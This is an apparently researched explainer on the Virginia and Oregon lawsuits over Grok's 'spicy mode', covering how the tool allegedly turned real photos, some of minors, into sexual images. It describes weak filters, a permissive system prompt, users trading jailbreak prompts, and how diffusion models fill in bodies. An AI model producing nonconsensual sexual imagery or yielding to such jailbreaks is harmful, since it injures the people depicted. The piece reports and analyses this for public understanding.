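# Grok's spicy mode as described in the Virginia and Oregon complaints

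## What is Grok's spicy mode, and who is suing over it?

Spicy mode is a setting for sexual content in Grok Imagine, the image and video tool of the AI chatbot Grok. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's company SpaceX and the SpaceX businesses that run Grok and the social network X. The states allege that users could turn an existing photo of a person into a nude or sexual image or video (Stanciuc, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, 2026). They allege that the people in the photos, some of them children, never agreed to this, and that the companies cut back on standard safeguards while telling the public that Grok was safe. Grok's maker responds that "bad actors" misused the tool and that it promptly tightened its protections. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

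### Grok, X and SpaceX

Grok is a general-purpose chatbot that responds to a user's typed questions or instructions with text, a picture or a video. Musk launched it in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2026) and the City of Baltimore (2026), which has its own lawsuit against the companies. Focal News' *Oregon AG Dan Rayfield Sues SpaceX Over Grok AI's Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) gives the date as 2022, which is probably a mistake.

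People can use Grok inside X (formerly Twitter), in a separate mobile app or on a website. The link with X matters most because X is full of photos that people have posted of themselves and each other. Once xAI, which developed Grok, built its image models into X, millions of users could easily alter pictures that others had posted. The D.C. Attorney General's Office made this point in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* images. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images in the app and on the website after X announced new limits.

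In January 2026, xAI owned both Grok and X, according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026). Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI hauled into court over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI that February, and that the AI business took the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October. SpaceX is therefore a defendant partly over events from before it owned either product, since the setting dates from summer 2025 and the public outcry from January 2026.

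Accounts of the lawsuits use different names for the same businesses. Blair and Lewis (2026), in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*, use the developer's old name. Duncan's press release for Oregon's Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable* (2026), uses "xAI" for the AI and social media subsidiaries together. Stanciuc describes SpaceXSI as the structure that houses X, the xAI lab and Grok. Baltimore's lawyers distinguished X, the platform, from X Corp., the company that owns and operates it.

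### The two senses of "spicy mode"

The states and the press use the name in two ways, often without saying which.

In the narrow sense, spicy mode is one setting in Grok Imagine. Focal News, reporting on Oregon's case, describes it as a feature that arrived in summer 2025 and let users generate sexual content, often, the state alleges, with a real person's face or likeness. In the broad sense, the name covers all of Grok's sexual image generation, on X and in the app, whatever setting the user had chosen. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, used the broad sense when he said in the November press release that the companies had treated the lack of safety measures as a feature, "which they promoted as 'spicy mode.'"

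The distinction affects both dates and numbers. Virginia says that image generation and editing reached all Grok users in December 2025, months after the setting first appeared, and the outcry over X followed that wider release. Counts of sexual images on X from those weeks cover spicy mode in the broad sense, so they don't show how many people ever switched the setting on.

Descriptions of the same event can differ depending on what "spicy mode" means. Focal News writes that in January 2026 X limited "the mode" to paid users. Rankin (2026), in the Associated Press report *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, writes that X blocked non-paying users from generating or editing images, which is much broader than restricting one setting.

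### NCII, CSAM and what a complaint is

Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a real person that somebody makes or shares without that person's consent. The images may be genuine, such as a private photo that a former partner posts, or fabricated. The lawsuits over Grok concern fabricated images, which the press usually calls deepfakes. The D.C. Attorney General's Office describes users who took ordinary images of people and, without their knowledge, digitally "undressed" them or placed them in sexual scenes.

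CSAM, or child sexual abuse material, includes AI-generated material as well as photographs and film. In a statement to the Associated Press, SpaceXSI condemned sexual content involving minors, "whether real or AI-generated," and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. The two sides agree that the material is unacceptable, but disagree about who is responsible for it and whether the companies did what they told the public they were doing.

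A complaint opens a lawsuit by setting out what the plaintiff believes happened, which law it says the defendant broke and what it wants the court to order. The plaintiff must still prove whatever the defendant disputes, and neither Virginia nor Oregon has proved anything yet. Lawyers also write complaints to persuade. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, writes that for these companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." This is a claim about intent, which is usually harder to prove than the absence of a filter.

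### The two lawsuits

Jones filed Virginia's suit in Richmond City Circuit Court, a state trial court, under the Virginia Consumer Protection Act (VCPA). Rayfield filed Oregon's in Multnomah County Circuit Court, the state trial court for Portland, under Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA). Such laws let an attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, sue a business for deceiving the public without waiting for an injured customer to sue. The defendants in both cases include SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI.

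Oregon's press release says that Rayfield filed in collaboration with Jones and calls Virginia's action "separate but similar." Both states hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. According to Rankin, both complaints draw heavily on news outlets' investigative reporting about the tool's release, the backlash and the company's response.

Much of the evidence is already public, so an outsider can check it against the original reporting. But an allegation that appears in both the Virginia and Oregon complaints doesn't count as two independent findings, because the states share lawyers and, to a large extent, sources.

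The two states are suing under different statutes before different judges, and neither court's ruling will bind the other. Both want the companies to give up the profits they made from the alleged conduct. Virginia also wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each willful violation of its act, and Oregon has asked for a jury trial. In published accounts, the suits also differ in emphasis. According to Rankin, Virginia's central charge is that the companies misrepresented Grok by claiming to have and enforce safeguards when they did not. Focal News reports that Oregon's lawyers also describe "material defects" in Grok, language closer to that used for a faulty appliance. Rayfield presents the case as part of a child-safety initiative, while the Virginia complaint describes the sexual content on X as "primarily of women."

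Some of this contrast may come from the coverage, since reporters have quoted Virginia's complaint far more than Oregon's. Oregon's complaint may also make allegations that appear only in accounts of the Virginia case, but it is safest to attribute those to Virginia alone.

In a brief public reply, SpaceXSI said that it had acted promptly when people found ways to misuse the image and video tool, that it takes action against accounts and notifies law enforcement when users try to break its safeguards, and that the individuals responsible should be prosecuted. In earlier cases, according to a Politico report relayed by Raw Story, the company likewise called its protections adequate and blamed individual users for evading them. It has also sued at least four men whom prosecutors had charged with using Grok to make CSAM.

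### Whether these are the first state suits

Stanciuc calls these the first lawsuits by US states over the issue. According to Raw Story, CNBC likewise reported that no other state had sued over Grok by 23 November, though attorneys general in several states were investigating. The claim is accurate if "state" is taken literally.

The city of Baltimore sued eight months before Virginia and Oregon did, also under a consumer protection law. Politico counted at least 16 similar cases pending in federal and state courts, some of them proposed class actions, in which a few plaintiffs ask to represent everyone in the same position. One of these, the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), was brought by three plaintiffs using the name Jane Doe, two of whom are minors. xAI had also already sued a state official. Griffith (2026), in *Elon Musk's AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification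 ban*, reported that xAI had challenged a new Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, meaning software that undresses people in pictures.

The two states had also given xAI notice in January 2026, when they joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in a letter to the company. Counts of the group vary slightly, but the Illinois Attorney General's Office lists 35 members, including several from US territories and some from solidly Republican states such as Idaho and Wyoming. They demanded that xAI explain how it would make Grok incapable of producing NCII and CSAM and how it would eliminate existing images. They also wanted users to be able to decide whether Grok could edit their content.

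The letter made the core argument of the later lawsuits. *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, a note by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that the attorneys general conceded that other AI platforms had similar problems and that outside "bad actors" played a part. They argued that Grok still deserved special attention because xAI had designed some of the behavior as "a feature, not a bug," a phrase Rayfield also used ten months later.

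Two of those 35 offices have sued so far, both led by Democrats. Jones told Politico that he hopes other attorneys general will follow, and blamed Republican control of Congress for the lack of federal action.

### Timeline

- 2023: Musk launches Grok and distributes it through X.
- Summer 2025: Spicy mode, in the narrow sense, becomes available, by the account in Focal News.
- December 2025: Image generation and editing reach all Grok users, according to Virginia.
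- January 2026: A global backlash begins, and xAI limits image-making to paying users.
- January 2026: Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily block Grok; California and the European Union open investigations.
- 23 January 2026: The attorneys general send their letter to xAI.
- February 2026: SpaceX buys xAI.
- 16 March 2026: The three Jane Does sue xAI in federal court in California.
- 24 March 2026: Baltimore sues in its local circuit court.
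- 27 July 2026: xAI sues Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison.
- October 2026: xAI becomes SpaceXSI, and a securities filing warns investors that Virginia is weighing legal action.
- 23 November 2026: Virginia and Oregon file their suits.

The Richmond court had not set a hearing when Willis (2026) covered the filing in *Virginia sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images*. By early December, reporters had described no formal answer from the companies in either state.

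The companies may well begin in Richmond by filing a demurrer, a request to dismiss a case on the ground that the alleged conduct, even if proven, would not violate the law. TikTok tried this in the same court when Jones's predecessor, Jason Miyares, sued it under the same act. The judge refused in October 2025, finding the allegations sufficient for every count to proceed, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Richmond City Circuit Court Rejects TikTok's Request to Dismiss Case*. A similar ruling would let Virginia's case against SpaceX proceed without deciding whether the allegations are true.

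## How do the states say one photo became a nude image or sexual video?

The Virginia Attorney General's office alleges in its press release on the Virginia case, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, that Grok needed only "a single existing photograph" to make lifelike pictures or videos of people nude, partly nude or in sexual acts. A user supplied a photo or pointed to one that somebody else had posted, then asked for a change or picked a setting, and Grok returned the result. The office adds that the people in the photos neither knew nor consented.

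An "existing" photo could be an old one. Stanciuc mentions plaintiffs in a class action who say people used Grok's tools to turn their childhood photos into abuse material.

Jones's description fits some parts of Grok better than others. People could use Grok to make sexual images in three ways, and the one called "Spicy" did not start from a photograph when it launched.

### The three routes

The routes overlap, because Spicy is a setting inside Grok Imagine, which people could open in the app or on the website.

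| | Spicy setting | @grok on X | App and website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 August 2025 | Open to all users in December 2025 | Grok Imagine from August 2025 |
| Users | Paying subscribers at launch | Any X user, until the January 2026 limit to paying users | Paying subscribers at launch, then everyone |
| Input | A picture that Grok had made from a text request | A photo in anyone's post, plus an instruction | Text or an uploaded photo |
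| Output | A short sexualized video | A still image in a public thread | Still images and short videos, which only the user saw at first |

Oregon's lawyers single out the Spicy setting, which they describe as a mode that let users turn AI-generated images into sexualized video clips, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). A user typed a description, Grok produced pictures, and the user chose one to animate with the Custom, Normal, Fun or Spicy preset.

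Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'* (NSFW means "not safe for work," or sexual content) reported that Grok Imagine would not make a video from text alone. At launch, it was open to subscribers to SuperGrok, which cost $300 a year, or X's Premium+, which Tom's Guide priced at $84 a year. The City of Baltimore alleges that the companies made the service free to everyone on about 7 August, three days after the launch, but does not say whether the free version included the Spicy preset.

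Early accounts differ on whether a user could start from their own photo rather than an image Grok had created. Tom's Guide mentioned only Grok's images, while ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, 'Spicy' Mode* (2025) reported that the video tool also took pictures from the user's gallery. Most likely, the video tool accepted uploads but the Spicy preset did not. In August 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and 14 other groups called in a letter for an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. EPIC's *Consumer safety groups are demanding an FTC investigation into Grok's 'Spicy' mode* (2025) reports that the groups acknowledged the platform did not then offer Spicy for real photos that users uploaded, a possibility they called even more concerning. The groups had reason to describe the product at its worst, so their acknowledgment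 is good evidence of how the setting worked that month.

The second route, on X, required no upload. A user who saw a photo in someone else's post could reply, tag the @grok account and ask for a change. X also had an "edit image" button that worked on existing posts and uploaded photos. The City of Baltimore's lawyers call the button a key driver of the spread of nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII). The city says Grok could produce up to four images from a text request in roughly three to five seconds.

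Because Grok replied in public, other people could already see the result before the person in the photo might come across it. KQED reports that a South Carolina woman, now a plaintiff in a federal suit against xAI, posted a fully clothed photo of herself on X on 2 January 2026. According to court filings, she discovered the next day that Grok had used the photo to generate an image of her and posted it publicly. She reported the image to X to try to get it taken down. Another woman, quoted by Baltimore's lawyers, said that other users had asked Grok to alter an image she had posted, and that it did so until the image showed her naked apart from a string around her waist.

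Oregon's lawyers stress how many people such a post could reach. Silverman reports that they cite filings in which SpaceX reported about 550 million monthly users for X and Grok combined in the year to March 2026. By the end of that period, about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features.

In the app and on the website, users worked out of public view. Baltimore says they could upload photos, alter them, and animate either an upload or a Grok-made picture into a clip of 6 to 15 seconds with AI-generated sound. The city also cites a WIRED investigation that found material there that was "vastly more explicit" than the images on X. According to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, a later version, Grok Imagine 1.0, required only text, with an image or video optional, and produced video with audio.

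This third route comes closest to Jones's statement, since it could start from one real photo and end in a video. It is also the hardest for outsiders to observe, because the person shown might never learn that the result existed unless the user shared it.

### Why one photo is enough

A general image model can do this without being built specially for undressing people. It learns from an enormous number of pictures, many with captions, how faces, bodies, fabric and light usually look and which words correspond to them. The same ability lets it put a cat in a raincoat or a person in a swimsuit.

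To edit a photo, the software first converts the user's instruction and the photo into numbers, which for the photo represent the face, hair, skin tone, pose, lighting and background. The model then generates a new picture to fit both. In a diffusion model, a common design, generation starts from random visual noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the photo and the instruction. The new picture stays close to the original except where the instruction calls for a change, so the face remains recognizable. The model fills the changed area with something plausible for the pose and lighting.

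The photograph doesn't show the body under the clothing, so the nude body that an image model fills in is invented, based on pictures of other people. A viewer sees a real face on a body that matches it in color, angle and shadow, and usually can't tell where the photograph ends.

Older deepfake programs that swapped faces in videos generally had to learn a person's face from hundreds or thousands of pictures, which gave most private individuals some protection. Newer models have already learned what people look like in general, so a single photo only has to supply what is specific to the target.

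To animate a photo, the model uses it as the first frame or as a reference and generates further frames that are consistent with one another. It keeps the face from frame to frame and invents whatever the photo did not show, such as the far side of the head. A preset like Spicy probably acts as a ready-made instruction about what should happen in the clip, which would explain why a user could get nudity without typing a request for it.

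A user may not need even one photo to generate a celebrity's likeness. Famous faces can appear so often in a model's training pictures that the name alone is enough to produce a recognizable image, and the first press tests of Spicy relied on this.

### What reporters found in August 2025

Reporter Jess Weatherbed tried the setting the week it launched and described the result in The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). She asked Grok Imagine for a picture of Taylor Swift celebrating at a music festival, without mentioning nudity. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Imagine Slammed for Creating Taylor Swift Deepfakes*, the tool could produce more than 30 images of Swift in suggestive outfits from a mild request like this. Weatherbed then used the Spicy preset to turn an image into a video.

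The video showed Swift tearing off her clothes until she was topless and wearing only underwear, according to The Independent. *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, by RAINN, a large US organization against sexual violence, quotes a passage saying this happened the first time Weatherbed used the tool. The only barrier she described was an age check that appeared once and asked for no proof, according to Common Dreams.

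The technology site TechCrunch got more mixed results when it tried a range of requests. LatestLY reports that many came back blurred and "moderated," though some produced semi-nude images. *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) collects reports of nude or suggestive clips of several celebrities, including the actor Timothée Chalamet.

So Grok Imagine had some kind of filter at launch, but it worked inconsistently. Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped draft a law against pornographic deepfakes, thought the outcome was intentional. "This is not misogyny by accident, it is by design," she told the BBC, in a remark repeated by Firstpost. TechCrunch's blurred pictures complicate that reading because they show the company was blocking part of what its tool could make. They are also consistent with a company that wanted to offer nudity but took too little care over who was shown nude.

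Weatherbed's test is strong evidence that she did not have to trick the system, because she clicked a button that the company had put there. In its response to the lawsuits, which Silverman quotes, SpaceXSI says that the people who tried to make explicit material were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards." That does not explain what happened to Weatherbed. The company may not have had the 2025 launch in mind, though, since it was answering a complaint about child abuse material and explicit images of real people, and it dates the misuse to "earlier this year." It also says that its protections are now designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people.

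The test is much weaker evidence for the claim about a "single existing photograph." One reporter tried Spicy on one of the most photographed women in the world, and the likeness came from her name, not an uploaded photo. That result can't establish that Spicy worked on an unknown person's photo, and the consumer groups said the feature was not yet available for that.

### How image editing reached everyone

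Virginia dates the wider release to December 2025 but, according to Rankin, gives no day. Lawyers for the City of Baltimore say that NCII output appeared to increase after the tool became free in August, then "exploded" with the release of Grok 4.1, a new version of the model with expanded image abilities, on about 17 November.

These dates probably mark different events: free access to Grok Imagine in August, a more capable model in November, and an easy way to use it on the photos in anyone's X feed in December. The editing feature on X must have launched by 29 December, because Baltimore's lawyers quote an estimate of Grok's sexualized output that starts that day and describes the period as following the launch.

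Even the product's name is an unreliable guide to when the change happened. In Silverman's account of the Oregon complaint, Grok Imagine launched on X around the turn of the year. But ETCentric reported in August 2025 that people could already use it through X. Oregon's lawyers may be using the name for the editing tools inside X posts, which would fit the other sources.

Someone who wanted to alter a neighbor's photo no longer had to save it, open another program and upload it. The results were also public, so other users could see what they could ask for. By early January, according to Baltimore's lawyers, users were repeatedly tagging Grok in public threads to have it edit photos to show women and girls in bikinis.

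The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Grok's user base "exploded overnight" that month as people discovered how easily they could make a realistic nude from a single photograph. That may explain some of the growth, but The Record gives no figures, and a free image editor would also have attracted people with innocent uses.

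### Which harms came from the Spicy setting?

The nudity in the August videos of celebrities came from the setting itself, after a user chose Spicy. Oregon's description of this harm, as Silverman reports it, closely matches the early press accounts. In both, the setting turned an AI-generated image into a sexualized clip.

Most of the pictures that flooded X in December and January came from ordinary image editing, which did not require a video preset. A user tagged @grok under a photo and asked in their own words for a change, for example to put the person in a bikini. The cases of the South Carolina woman and the woman whose posted image Grok altered until she was almost naked both fit this pattern.

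Users of the app and website had both the Spicy preset and free-form editing, so it is hard to tell from an explicit clip which one produced it.

According to Stanciuc's account of the lawsuits, spicy mode itself turned existing photos into nude images and videos. This conflicts with what the consumer groups wrote in August 2025, unless the company later let people use the setting on uploads, and Stanciuc gives no date for such a change. Oregon's wording may also cover more than it seems to, since a real photo edited by Grok is, strictly speaking, an AI-generated image.

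Virginia's lawyers write, in a sentence The Record quotes, that the company stripped out safeguards and marketed a spicy mode "built to produce nudity" to push Grok "to tens of millions of new users." That sentence combines spicy mode and the wider rollout, which came about four months apart. According to Kelley Drye, the January 2026 letter from the attorneys general had already cited spicy mode as an example of how xAI built explicit content into its models, alongside reports of thousands of images of children in minimal clothing. StateScoop, covering Baltimore's suit, calls what became free in August a "clothing-removal feature." Baltimore's lawyers called it only "this service," though under a heading about Grok's "undressing" capability.

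Because the states use "Spicy" loosely, the companies could argue that it was a setting for adult content, that at launch it did not accept photos of real people, and that the states are using a provocative name to describe what individuals did with a general-purpose editor. That argument would be strongest against any claim that the setting caused the flood of sexual content on X.

It would be less effective against the broader case, because the preset and the editing tools were part of the same company's product and both could put a real person's face on a sexualized body. If the company knew from the August tests that Grok Imagine would undress a recognizable woman even when the user hadn't asked for it, it had more than three months' warning before it gave every X user a way to edit other people's photos.

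## Which safeguards do the states say were missing?

Oregon says Grok lacked at least four protections that it calls standard in the industry: testing by deliberate attack before release, filters on requests and results, outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people get past the limits. Virginia adds that xAI's written instructions to Grok were too permissive. It calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature," and both states say the gaps were deliberate.

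To prove its claim about missing safeguards, Virginia would have to show both what Grok lacked and why. According to Rankin, the state's complaint says in one place that the company "stripped out" standard safeguards and in another that the defendants "declined to implement" them. If xAI removed a working safeguard, an earlier version of Grok should have refused more requests, and the state could look for evidence of that in the company's records. Rankin's examples all describe weak or missing protections, but none shows xAI removing one.

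### The four protections on Oregon's list

According to Silverman's summary, Oregon alleges that xAI lacked "adequate" testing and filtering and "effective" monitoring. Because of those adjectives, the state can win even if xAI did some of each. *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), the class action complaint by three young plaintiffs, explains more fully how such protections work. The plaintiffs' lawyers have an interest in making the industry's standards sound strict and settled, but their technical descriptions are mostly routine.

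In **red-teaming**, a company hires outside experts to try to defeat a model's safeguards and make it misbehave, then fixes the weaknesses they find before releasing it to the public. The company can repeat the tests later, since an update may introduce new weaknesses.

In a test The Verge published in August 2025, a reporter got a topless video of Taylor Swift on her first try. That is the best public evidence for Oregon on this point. A competent red team would have tried a famous woman's name on the first day. Either xAI's testers didn't, or they did and the company released the tool anyway.

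xAI said at the time that it did test. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, about two weeks after Grok Imagine launched, states that the company continually evaluates and improves its models' resistance to attacks on their safeguards. But one of the benchmarks it names for measuring safety covers knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction, which has no bearing on whether an image tool will undress someone. The company may have tested its chatbot seriously and its image tool hardly at all.

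**Filtering** can happen at two points. A prompt filter rejects requests containing words or phrases that seek sexual or abusive content. This takes little computing power, but it misses requests that sound innocent, as the reporter's did. An output filter uses a classifier, a separate model trained to sort images into categories, to check the finished picture against the company's rules before the user sees it. The system withholds any picture that fails.

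Oregon says Grok's filtering was inadequate at both points. TechCrunch's testers got blurred, "moderated" results in August 2025, so Grok must have had some filtering. The evidence therefore favors the milder reading of Oregon's allegation, that xAI's filters let too much through.

Filtering was difficult partly because xAI wanted to sell a product that allowed some adult nudity. A classifier can recognize nudity fairly well, but nothing in a picture shows whether the person agreed to it. A company that bans all nudity can ignore consent, whereas xAI's filters also had to distinguish real people from invented ones and adults from children. The Jane Does' lawyers go too far when they say that nobody can prevent a model that makes sexual images of adults from making them of minors, since a filter can stop some of those images. But the filter has to judge age from a face and body, and it will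 make mistakes with people who are near 18.

Oregon says Grok lacked adequate **outside evaluation**, in which people who don't work for the developer test the model and report what they find. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that xAI had just released its chatbot model Grok 4 without a safety report. Developers usually write these reports themselves, but outsiders have little to check without one.

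After the scandal had begun, the US children's media group Common Sense Media tested Grok's mobile app, website and @grok account on X. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), dated 22 January, rated the overall risk "Unacceptable," citing poor age checks and "failing content moderation." Apple's store rated the same app as suitable from age 13. Parents could use the assessment as a warning, but it came too late to change what xAI released in December.

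This is the hardest of Oregon's four protections to call an industry standard. Even the Jane Does' lawyers, who name 11 standard measures, don't list it separately. They mention outside experts only as people a company hires for red-teaming.

**Monitoring of bypasses** means watching for new ways users get around the limits and closing them. Virginia's allegation is more specific than Oregon's. Rankin reports that, according to Virginia, users openly traded "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to defeat a model's limits, and the companies failed to deal with them promptly. If users were trading these prompts in public, the companies could have found them as easily as anyone else.

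Oregon also cites the companies' reports to the CyberTipline, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's system for reporting suspected online child exploitation. According to Silverman, xAI and X Corp. together filed 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of almost 90 percent. Oregon treats the increase as a sign of weak safeguards, but it could also mean that the companies were looking harder. The totals cover everything the companies reported, including material that Grok had no part in.

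Oregon also says that xAI has submitted more than 135,000 reports since 2025, but that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 because the rest lacked information they needed. If that is right, xAI was detecting suspicious material, but most of its reports were of little use to investigators at first.

The Jane Does' list also includes removing sexual and abusive pictures from a model's training data. This may matter more than any filter, because a model trained on few nude images is bad at producing them whatever the user types, while a filter has to work every time.

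### Grok's published instructions

A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. Virginia says that xAI's published system prompt materials told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. In the complaint's words, the materials "imposed minimal restrictions on sexual content."

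The line about "teenage" and "girl" is literally true, since people of 18 and 19 are teenagers and many adults call grown women girls. A developer might write it to stop a chatbot from refusing harmless requests, such as a scene in a novel about college students. But together, the two instructions push the model toward fulfilling a request for a sexual image of a "teenage girl", which a cautious system would refuse because it can't tell how old the girl is. If the request includes a photo of a real person, a wrong guess about her age could produce child sexual abuse material.

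Virginia's argument depends on which prompt text was in use when users made the images, and Rankin's account doesn't say when the text it describes was in use. xAI changed its prompts often. In July 2025, for example, Fortune reported that xAI had told users it had "tweaked the prompts" to correct Grok 4's behavior and had posted the details on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

The published prompts also did not always match the ones in use. That same month, the software developer Simon Willison searched the history of the published prompts for a line that xAI had blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts and did not find it. He wrote that xAI was updating the public copy by hand and urged the company to automate the process. Virginia will therefore need xAI's internal records to show that the permissive wording was in use in December 2025 and January 2026.

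It will also need to show that the system prompt's wording affected pictures. Grok combines a language model, which reads and writes text, with image models. The Jane Does' complaint describes one of these, code-named Aurora, which xAI added in December 2024. A system prompt normally guides the language model. When someone tagged @grok under a photo, the request probably went through the language model before reaching an image model, so the instruction to "assume good intent" could have affected whether it was passed on. When someone pressed a preset button in Grok Imagine, the system prompt may have had no effect.

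The system prompt is better evidence of xAI's attitude than of what caused any particular image. Somebody at the company considered how Grok should treat the word "teenage" in a sexual request and wrote a permissive instruction. That helps Virginia argue intent, which it otherwise has to infer from how Grok behaved.

### How Grok compares with other image tools

Virginia says most major AI developers designed their products so that people could not use them to make sexualized images. The Jane Does' lawyers go further, saying "nearly all" companies that make and sell AI adopted standard guardrails. They name Google's Imagen and Veo, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Sora, Midjourney and Runway as well-known image and video generators, and cite Google's and OpenAI's technical documents on how they train their models. Such documents show what a company intended to block, but they are weaker evidence of what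 its product refused once millions of people were using it.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives the states some independent support. It advises the public that Grok's moderation "appears limited," unlike that of some other chatbots, and that Grok has no content filters for young people. But eSafety says "some" where Virginia says "most," and eSafety's advice covers Grok in general, including its conversation, not just spicy mode.

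The attorneys general were more careful in their January 2026 letter and, as Kelley Drye notes, conceded that other AI platforms had similar problems. Silverman interviewed a Pennsylvania mother who says a classmate of her teenage daughter used a much less famous app, Movely, to make sexualized videos of the daughter and four other girls. Prosecutors charged the boy with harassment. The case does not contradict Virginia's claim about major developers, but it shows that a teenager could make such videos without Grok.

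Virginia's claim is too strong if taken literally, because determined users can get something past almost any filter. The state could defend a narrower claim that leading rivals usually refused a plain request to undress someone in a photo, while Grok often complied. Testing this would mean giving each tool the same requests and the same photos of consenting adults in the same week, then counting the refusals. Neither Rankin nor Silverman mentions such a test in the complaints.

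The number of images on X is a poor guide to how much worse Grok's filters were than its rivals'. Grok posted its images publicly on X, while images made with rival tools mostly stay in private chats until someone shares them, so similar misuse of those tools would be harder to see. But xAI could see the misuse as it happened, in public replies on a site it owned, which makes a slow response harder to excuse.

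### What warnings did the company have?

Only warnings from before December 2025 can show that xAI knew the risk when it gave image editing to everyone on X. The clearest was the consumer groups' letter of 15 August calling for an investigation of Grok Imagine. The groups wrote to regulators, so Virginia and Oregon would still have to show that xAI's managers knew of the letter, though it was public and concerned one of the company's newest products.

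Winters (2026) revisited that request for the Consumer Federation of America in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*. He wrote that in August the app had "included friction for using real photos," and that xAI had since chosen to let the Grok account on X make intimate images of people on command, in a public feed. If he is right about the friction, this is the closest the public evidence comes to showing that xAI removed a safeguard, as Virginia's phrase "stripped out" implies. But xAI may have left the restriction in the app and built a new tool on X without it.

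A warning may also have come from inside the company. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety in developing Grok. He says the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders. These are a dismissed employee's claims, but if his complaints covered image generation, they would be much stronger evidence of what xAI knew than an outside group's letter, because he made them directly to people who could have acted on them.

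The January 2026 warnings came too late to affect the decision to release the tool, but they are relevant to how the company responded. Winters renewed his request on 5 January and wrote that regulators in India, Canada, the UK and elsewhere in Europe had already begun to act. On 16 January, California demanded that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of these images (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

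The letter from 35 attorneys general followed a week later. By then xAI had met with some of them to describe its efforts, and they accepted that its new measures seemed to have reduced the volume of images. But they wrote that the company had built these tools and let them "run rampant for a time," and so "must do more than disable their use." They asked for proof that the measures were effective, durable and consistently enforced, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office. They also objected that X had failed to honor people's requests to remove images, and they wanted xAI to suspend the users responsible and report them to the authorities.

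After that letter, the companies could hardly say they hadn't been told what the states expected. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images in the app and on the website, and the longer they could, the weaker any defense based on surprise becomes.

### SpaceXSI's reply

SpaceXSI responded on the day of the lawsuits in a statement posted on X and emailed to Newsweek, where Silverman quotes it. The company blamed users who deliberately broke its terms of service and worked to get around its safeguards. It said that it promptly tightened its protections, reports offenders to law enforcement and wants them prosecuted.

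The statement also says that classifiers screen every prompt before Grok generates an image and check every output afterward, and that the company keeps testing and adjusting its defenses as abusers change tactics.

This directly answers Oregon's allegations about filtering and monitoring, at least for November 2026. But the company describes its classifiers in the present tense and doesn't say when it introduced them. It also gives no error rate, and a system that checks every picture can still miss some prohibited ones. A classifier that missed one in a hundred would let through 10,000 for every million prohibited images Grok produced.

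The statement, as Silverman quotes it, includes nothing about red-teaming before the August or December releases, outside evaluation, or the system prompt. This leaves three of the states' more specific allegations without a public answer. The omissions aren't admissions, since a company that has just been sued has good reason to say little.

The company's account of its users better fits those who traded jailbreak prompts to defeat Grok's limits than the many others who simply tagged Grok under a photo and asked it to put the person in a bikini. Baltimore argues in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026) that Grok sexualized people after "only limited prompts" because of choices built into the model. Users who made such simple requests may still have broken the terms of service, but they hadn't circumvented anything if Grok did what they asked the first time.

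SpaceXSI says its protections should refuse explicit images of real people, which leaves another gap because a picture of a stranger in a bikini may not count as explicit. Such pictures were a large part of what people complained about in January, and a filter that worked exactly as the company describes could still allow them.

Whether the company acted "promptly" depends on which event you count from. X announced limits on editing photos of real people on 14 January 2026, about two weeks after the surge of images began and more than five months after The Verge published its test.

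## How was it marketed, and was Grok a lagging product?

xAI did promote Grok as a chatbot with a "rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions," as Virginia alleges. But the company wrote both phrases in November 2023, when Grok could reply only in text. "Built to produce nudity" is the state's own description of a setting that came out almost two years later. Grok also had far fewer users than ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, so Virginia is on firm ground in calling it a "lagging product." The public figures don't show how many new users came for sexual images.

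### Where the slogans came from

| Phrase | Who wrote it | When | What Grok could make then |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rebellious streak" | xAI | November 2023 | Text |
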